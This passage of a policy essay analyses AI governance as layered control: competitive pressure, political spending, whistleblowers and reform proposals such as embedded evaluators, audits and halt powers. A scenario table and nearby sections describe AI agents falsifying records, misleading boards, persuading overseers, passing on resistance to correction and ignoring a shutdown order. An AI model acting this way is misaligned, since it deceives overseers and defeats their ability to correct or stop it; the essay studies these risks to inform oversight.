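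Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, its loading, the berth, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Each decision-maker was trying to do their own job efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined.

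Backup safeguards can hide this movement, because when one weakens, the others still catch the problem. Four independent safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in 10,000. If pressure at work raises each safeguard's miss rate to three in ten, together they will miss 81 in 10,000, but staff who look at any one safeguard will see only that its miss rate has tripled.

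Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen at an AI developer. Staff grant exceptions to access rules and never withdraw them, remove alerts that have not caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents submit more code. Their account is unconfirmed, and it assumes that the agents are not trying to evade the safeguards. An agent that was trying to evade them could exploit each weakness as it appeared.

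Competitive pressure also affects controllers outside the company. Rasmussen writes that in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition made insurers and national authorities ineffective, and that shipowners influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships. AI auditors could face the same pressure, since the White House Accord lets developers choose who audits them.

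Safety campaigns can push the other way, though Rasmussen warns that they work only while the campaign's pressure continues. Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause and New York's weakened RAISE Act look like moves towards the limit. OpenAI moved away from it by making its monitoring stricter after July, but only after learning from an attack where the limit was.

### Political money

Companies can also try to change the limits legislators set for them. Two political groups fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of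 it from Anthropic.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

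In its best-known victory, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Money alone probably did not decide the race, because Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed.

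Elon Musk spent far more than either group. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* reports that he put about $224 million into supporting Republicans in his home state of Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and politicians may fear those voters more than they fear the industry's advertisements.

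Opponents of regulation need less support than its advocates. Most bills need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Advocates must also win over the House and usually the president. The industry can therefore keep a constraint from becoming law even if it fails to elect a friendly majority.

Lobbying continues between elections. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. People also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser to the developer Mistral and held a stake in the company. In 2023 he argued against strict rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy then proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but the final Act kept binding duties.

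Paul Christiano worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and has now joined OpenAI's board. He has warned of loss of control more openly than most directors. Moves between industry and government can give the government expertise it would otherwise lack, but they also risk regulatory capture. Capture is hard to detect because it can happen without bribery, for example when officials come to share the industry's view of the risks or avoid offending future employers.

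Anthropic's spending is also an attempt to influence its own regulators. Stricter rules may be good for the public, but a large company can still favour rules it can meet more cheaply than its competitors can.

### AI systems that influence their overseers

The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World* lists propaganda, legal influence and trickery among the ways an AI system could act on the levels above it, whether a person directs it to or it pursues a goal of its own.

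Experiments support the claim that AI can persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain. Training and prompting made the models more persuasive, but the models tended to be less accurate where these methods worked best. In a 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

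Regulators are harder to persuade than participants in an experiment because they have colleagues, advisers and time to check claims. There appears to be no public case of an AI system influencing an official to avoid control. For now, it is more likely that lobbyists will use AI to argue their case, or that busy officials and directors will rely on AI summaries of long safety reports. If the model under review wrote the summary, it would shape its overseers' beliefs even without deliberate deception.

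### Staff who can object

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of its models.

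Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared that under pressure to race, companies would "skip steps in the oversight process". His warning is therefore weak evidence of past wrongdoing, but outsiders learned from it what people inside expected. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both men said current models did not threaten extinction.

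The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes how lawmakers from both parties, including some who had rarely spoken about AI, responded within days to two researchers' posts. The posts reached legislators faster than any report the law requires. OpenAI's incidents had already alarmed many of these lawmakers, so the response was not all due to Coxon, and Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December.

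California's whistleblower rules for AI developers would probably not have protected a warning like his if he had stayed, because they do not cover posts to the public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a similar gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

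Staff can also restrain a company. Greg Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit.

Automating research would weaken this check. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* observes that fewer people means fewer potential whistleblowers, and that a small group is easier to corrupt or coerce. Suppose Alder is hiding a serious danger and each researcher who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of speaking out. With 1,000 researchers, somebody almost certainly will. With 50, the chance that anyone speaks out is about 40%, and with ten it is below 10%. Automated work leaves detailed logs, which could partly replace human witnesses, but only if someone independent can read them and the agents have not falsified them.

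### From a missing rule to a system beyond correction

These failures could combine into a single path at Alder:

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No law requires approval before internal use, so Alder's board leaves the decision to management | Observed gap in American law; how boards handle internal use is mostly not public |
| 2 | To keep up with Birch, its rival, Alder gives a new model access to its research code before testing is complete | Developers do use models internally before release; how often competition makes them skip tests is not known |
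| 3 | Monitoring still has settings for the previous model, and exceptions to the rules accumulate | Plausible pattern, not confirmed at any developer |
| 4 | Agents take over most of the research, and few people remain who understand it or could object | Automation has begun; the loss of objectors is conjecture |
| 5 | Agents falsify some records, and the board and regulators receive reassuring reports | Small-scale falsification observed; no known case of it misleading a board |
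| 6 | The agents help train a successor and pass on a tendency to resist correction | Laboratory experiments show that traits can pass between related models through training data; the rest is conjecture |
| 7 | Officials order a shutdown, but copies are running elsewhere and ignore the order | Models have evaded shutdown in some laboratory tests; no known case of lasting escape |

Barrett and colleagues suggest that the last order could fail if a system that checks who is giving it commands manipulates the check and treats its real controller as an imposter.

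The early steps are much better supported than the later ones, and no known incident has followed the whole path. It can also be interrupted at many points. A test in step 2, a reviewer in step 3 or a resignation in step 4 could each stop it, but by step 7 a regulator's legal powers may no longer matter. Other paths could skip several steps, for example if someone steals a model and runs it without safeguards.

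### Do the upper layers matter?

One objection is that the outcome will depend on technical alignment, meaning success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A careless board would do little harm if researchers solved alignment, and without a solution even a careful board could not control a system that outwits it.

This is partly right. If a model can hide its aims from every available test, then directors, regulators and judges will all rely on the same false result, and a better test would help more than another committee. But someone still has to decide how much time and computing power safety researchers get, and whether to train the next model before they have succeeded. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan yet makes that decision more important. Some failures have little to do with alignment. For example, Anthropic's models could enter other organisations' systems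 in 2026 partly because staff had left a test connected to the internet.

Another objection is that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that businesses and public services take decades to absorb a new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals and power companies, for example, do not give a model control as soon as it does well on a test.

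The argument is strongest for the wider economy and weakest inside a frontier developer, which can put a new model to work on its own code the same day. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no hospital or power company had adopted them. Slow adoption elsewhere also depends partly on the upper layers, because regulators and the threat of lawsuits make organisations more cautious. If progress slows, a law that takes 32 months will be less out of date when it comes into force, and regulators, boards and courts will have a better chance of keeping up.

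## What would strengthen the layers, and at what cost?

Regulators and directors rely heavily on what a developer tells them, and most regulators' orders take effect only at release. The main reform proposals of autumn 2026 try to give them better information, the power to act earlier, or both. Two came on 30 November from people the rules would bind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law for frontier developers. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's capability.

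### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted such evaluators to report incidents, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Embedded evaluators at OpenAI in June might have seen the alerts about the agents' message board without waiting for someone to pass them upwards.

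In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

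METR published two reports on 5 November, after an investigation that began before the October arrangement. METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator reading only Anthropic's report would have had trouble reaching that view.

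METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main points. A law could fix this by giving officials the full report under a duty of confidentiality.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Six people will miss things, as he says, but a company can hire more evaluators fairly easily. A harder problem is that embedded evaluators can only warn. If METR found a dangerous training run, it could tell Anthropic's managers and the public, but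 somebody else would have to stop it. No federal law requires a developer to let evaluators in or to keep them, which is why Amodei wants to make the arrangement mandatory.

### Auditors the developer does not choose

An auditor judges whether a company meets a standard. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The White House Accord already provides for them, but under it each company picks its own auditor.

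Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, summarises Amodei's version. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and a government body or licensed outsiders would test the models. A House bill also relies on accredited auditors. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms, but a competent firm may still favour the client who pays it.

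Economists including Esther Duflo tested a remedy for this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could copy most of this by charging every large developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

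Rechecking would be harder for AI than for chimney smoke, which anyone can measure again, because experts disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to resist control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a blueprint that OpenAI published in June. It argues that the blueprint lists obligations that have to be met in sequence, and that some depend on steps OpenAI does not mention. An audit law passed before experts agree on the tests could produce a lot of paperwork that reveals little about the models.

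Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that legislators can write risk-report requirements that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. Embedded evaluators would help because they could compare the official report with what staff say internally.

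### A power to halt

Amodei proposes letting the government block both releases and internal training. This would fill the largest gap in American AI law, since no statute clearly allows officials to stop a training run on safety grounds.

Senators had discussed part of this idea in September. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) names the main negotiators as John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They were considering letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test a company's products. They were also debating how to involve federal courts if the government wanted to block a model it considered unsafe, and had not decided how much power to give officials.

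Who has to go to court first matters a great deal. If officials need a judge's approval before they can block Alder's new model, Alder can keep selling it while the judge reads the evidence. If the order takes effect at once and Alder has to challenge it, Alder loses sales during the delay. A compromise would let an emergency order last two or three weeks, after which only a judge could extend it. But the senators were discussing the release of models, not training or internal use.

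Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is a single point of failure for Amodei's whole plan. He complains that Amodei's essay explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives this objection some force, because an official who can halt a training run can also threaten to do so for political reasons.

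Court review, written reasons and a narrow legal test would make such abuse harder than it is now, when officials can suspend a model with an unpublished letter. These safeguards would not help if officials were too timid or too friendly with the industry to use the power.

Some members of Congress also want certain AI companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach, according to the Associated Press. This addresses a different failure, in which someone rightly orders a system to stop and it keeps running. The switch should be fairly cheap, since OpenAI has already built an emergency-stop system, Control Room. But a switch reaches only the copies a company knows about, so a useful law would require companies to keep an up-to-date list of running copies and hold regular drills. No switch could reach copies that others run from stolen or published weights.

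### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Developers increasingly use each new model to help make the next one. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei says current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. He wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

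Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time. It also reports that he thinks even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

The difference between 14 and 90 days is large compared with how quickly Anthropic finishes new models. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models had completion dates in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Under a 14-day rule, researchers could have used the July model from mid-August at the latest. Under a 90-day rule, they would have had to wait until at least the end of September, when the second model had probably finished training and the third may have too. Researchers under the 90-day rule would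 therefore usually be working with a model one or two generations old.

That would slow them down without stopping them. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those figures are accurate, going back to Mythos 5 would halve the gain. But they come from informal polls and interviews, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

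The longer period also seems to better match the time outsiders need to study a model. METR's investigation took 11 weeks and covered one company. Evaluators could do a quicker check in two weeks, but they would have little time to follow up on anything odd.

A company might avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements internally, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The safety exception is also weak, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher. An evaluator inside the company could look into both problems, which is a good reason to adopt the two measures together. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so for now the company can drop its 14-day rule at any time.

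### Limits on capability

Altman and Brockman would allow each step up in capability only once the safeguards have been shown to be good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

They propose using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Evaluators give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word, or part of a word, that came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Raising those probabilities to one in two would lower the perplexity to 2, which is a better score.

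Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, costs little to measure and remains useful after models answer every question on a test correctly. But further training with reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so the model could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. The test of whether people can monitor a model is more closely related to the problem of control, but nobody has yet proposed a number for it.

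Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the OpenAI essay does not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In control terms, the essay proposes a constraint without specifying a controller. Amodei's fifth principle also ties training and deployment to capability thresholds, but he would give the government power to enforce them.

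### A duty of care

The September Senate talks also covered a duty of care, under which a developer would have to show the commerce secretary, on request, that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Courts decide much the same question in ordinary negligence suits after someone has been hurt. A duty that officials can enforce before anyone is hurt would also bind developers that keep their published safety frameworks vague.

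Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Companies dislike this uncertainty, and an official with a grudge could exploit it. But the duty would not become obsolete when models change, and the department could publish examples of acceptable practice and update them every few months. Amodei insists that a company which follows new safety rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the examples and ignore a danger nobody had thought to list.

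### What Congress may do

According to the Associated Press, the leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules for high-risk models. By 4 December Congress had passed none of them, and lawmakers had not agreed which to include in a final bill.

Some lawmakers would go further. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

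The Democrats' victory makes hearings and subpoenas very likely in 2027, because a majority can start them without the president. Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee's. New laws will be harder to pass, because most bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, saying existing powers were enough. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

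Incident reporting and independent evaluation look like the best candidates, since some Republicans already support limits on AI and the companies have accepted much of their substance. Sponsors could also attach a measure to a bill that has to pass, as lawmakers were trying to do in late November with three export-control bills they hoped to include in the annual defence legislation (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*).

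A deal could take some powers away from the states. The version under discussion in September would have stopped them from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz would accept preemption only on the specific points that a federal law covers. Companies have a fair complaint about 50 different reporting forms, but Congress could standardise the forms without forbidding stricter rules.

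### Rules written by the leaders

Le Pogam also argues that companies with large legal teams will write the rules and keep newcomers out. Anthropic published a framework in June that is meant to avoid this by covering few companies. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

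This protects small start-ups, but a company that grows past the threshold would face the full cost at once. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take 20% of revenue at a developer earning $500 million and about 0.2% at Anthropic. Lawmakers could phase the duties in or charge fees in proportion to revenue. Smaller developers would probably still be at some disadvantage, which may be worth accepting because a newcomer's model can be as dangerous as an established company's.

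### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Good intentions are a weak defence under American antitrust law when rivals agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

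Alder and Birch would face a similar problem if they agreed to delay their models by six months, because anyone the agreement harmed could sue for three times their losses. Each company could safely decide to wait on its own, and both could lobby Congress for a law that made everyone wait. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

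Congress could exempt safety agreements between AI companies from antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei as favouring limited exemptions. Companies might use meetings about safety to divide up customers or keep prices high, so an exemption would need to be narrow and an official would need to attend. A compulsory waiting period would avoid this problem because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

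### China

Any American slowdown could give Chinese developers time to catch up. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. A 90-day wait would at first delay progress by less than three months, because research would continue with older models. But the delay would recur with every generation of models, and over several years it could erase the lead.

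Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through the three export-control bills. Among other things, they would tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger in practice than Amodei does, particularly on whether China would push far beyond the present frontier. Neither can be sure. Export controls could also make Beijing less willing to agree to limits of its own. But being ahead of China would not help American developers if they lost control of a system.

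### Resilience instead of central control

Narayanan and Kapoor would put less effort into restricting who can build powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that such restrictions concentrate power, reduce competition and fail badly once a single developer gets around them. They prefer resilience, which means preparing many parts of society to withstand and recover from harm. For example, companies and hospitals would strengthen their computer security, and governments would protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents.

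Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Stronger passwords would probably have kept Anthropic's models out of the systems they entered by mistake, regardless of what any regulator did. AI can also help with the repairs. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching.

Resilience works best if dangers arrive slowly enough for people to learn from the early ones. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how this might happen because developers of products such as self-driving cars must wait for failures in real conditions before they can learn from them. Research inside a developer has fewer such delays, and METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress at Anthropic. Resilience also cannot help people recover from a permanent loss of control. It is worth investing in under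 almost any view of the risk, but it cannot replace someone with the power to stop a training run unless such a loss is very unlikely.

### Stopping altogether

Some campaigners think every measure above is too weak. In early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Phil Aroneanu, its director, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

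The case for a halt is stronger than it was a few years ago, because developers themselves now say they may lose control of future models. A halt also requires less of regulators than the alternatives do, because an inspector can more easily check whether a huge data centre is training a new model than whether that model's safeguards are adequate.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can make it safe. The first reason does not apply to a pause that China joined, and Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". In their November essay,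 Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

A ban on large training runs would get harder to enforce over time, since developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. The threshold might need to fall every year, until the ban covered ordinary businesses and universities. A permanent ban would also give up medical and scientific benefits even if researchers later solved the control problem. A halt that ends once developers meet stated safety conditions would avoid that loss, and it closely resembles Amodei's capability thresholds with the first one set at today's models. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether current safeguards are good enough to justify the next training run.

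| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Warnings do not reach anyone outside the company | Few evaluators, heavy redactions, no power to stop anything |
| Mandatory independent audits | Officials rely on the developer's own account | Auditors may please whoever pays them; few agreed tests |
| Government power to halt training or release | No official can give the order in time | Officials may abuse the power or fail to use it |
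| Shutdown requirement | The order comes but the system keeps running | Cannot reach unknown, stolen or published copies |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Models change faster than people can study them | Slower research; loopholes for small steps and safety work |
| Capability limits | No constraint on how powerful a model may become | No agreed measure or starting point |
| Duty of care | Companies promise less to avoid liability | Uncertain meaning |
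| Antitrust exemption for safety agreements | Competition punishes a company that waits alone | Rivals may collude on prices or customers |
| Resilience | Harm spreads when every other control has failed | No help after a permanent loss of control |
| Ban or halt | No set of controllers can manage the system | Lost benefits; needs other countries to join |
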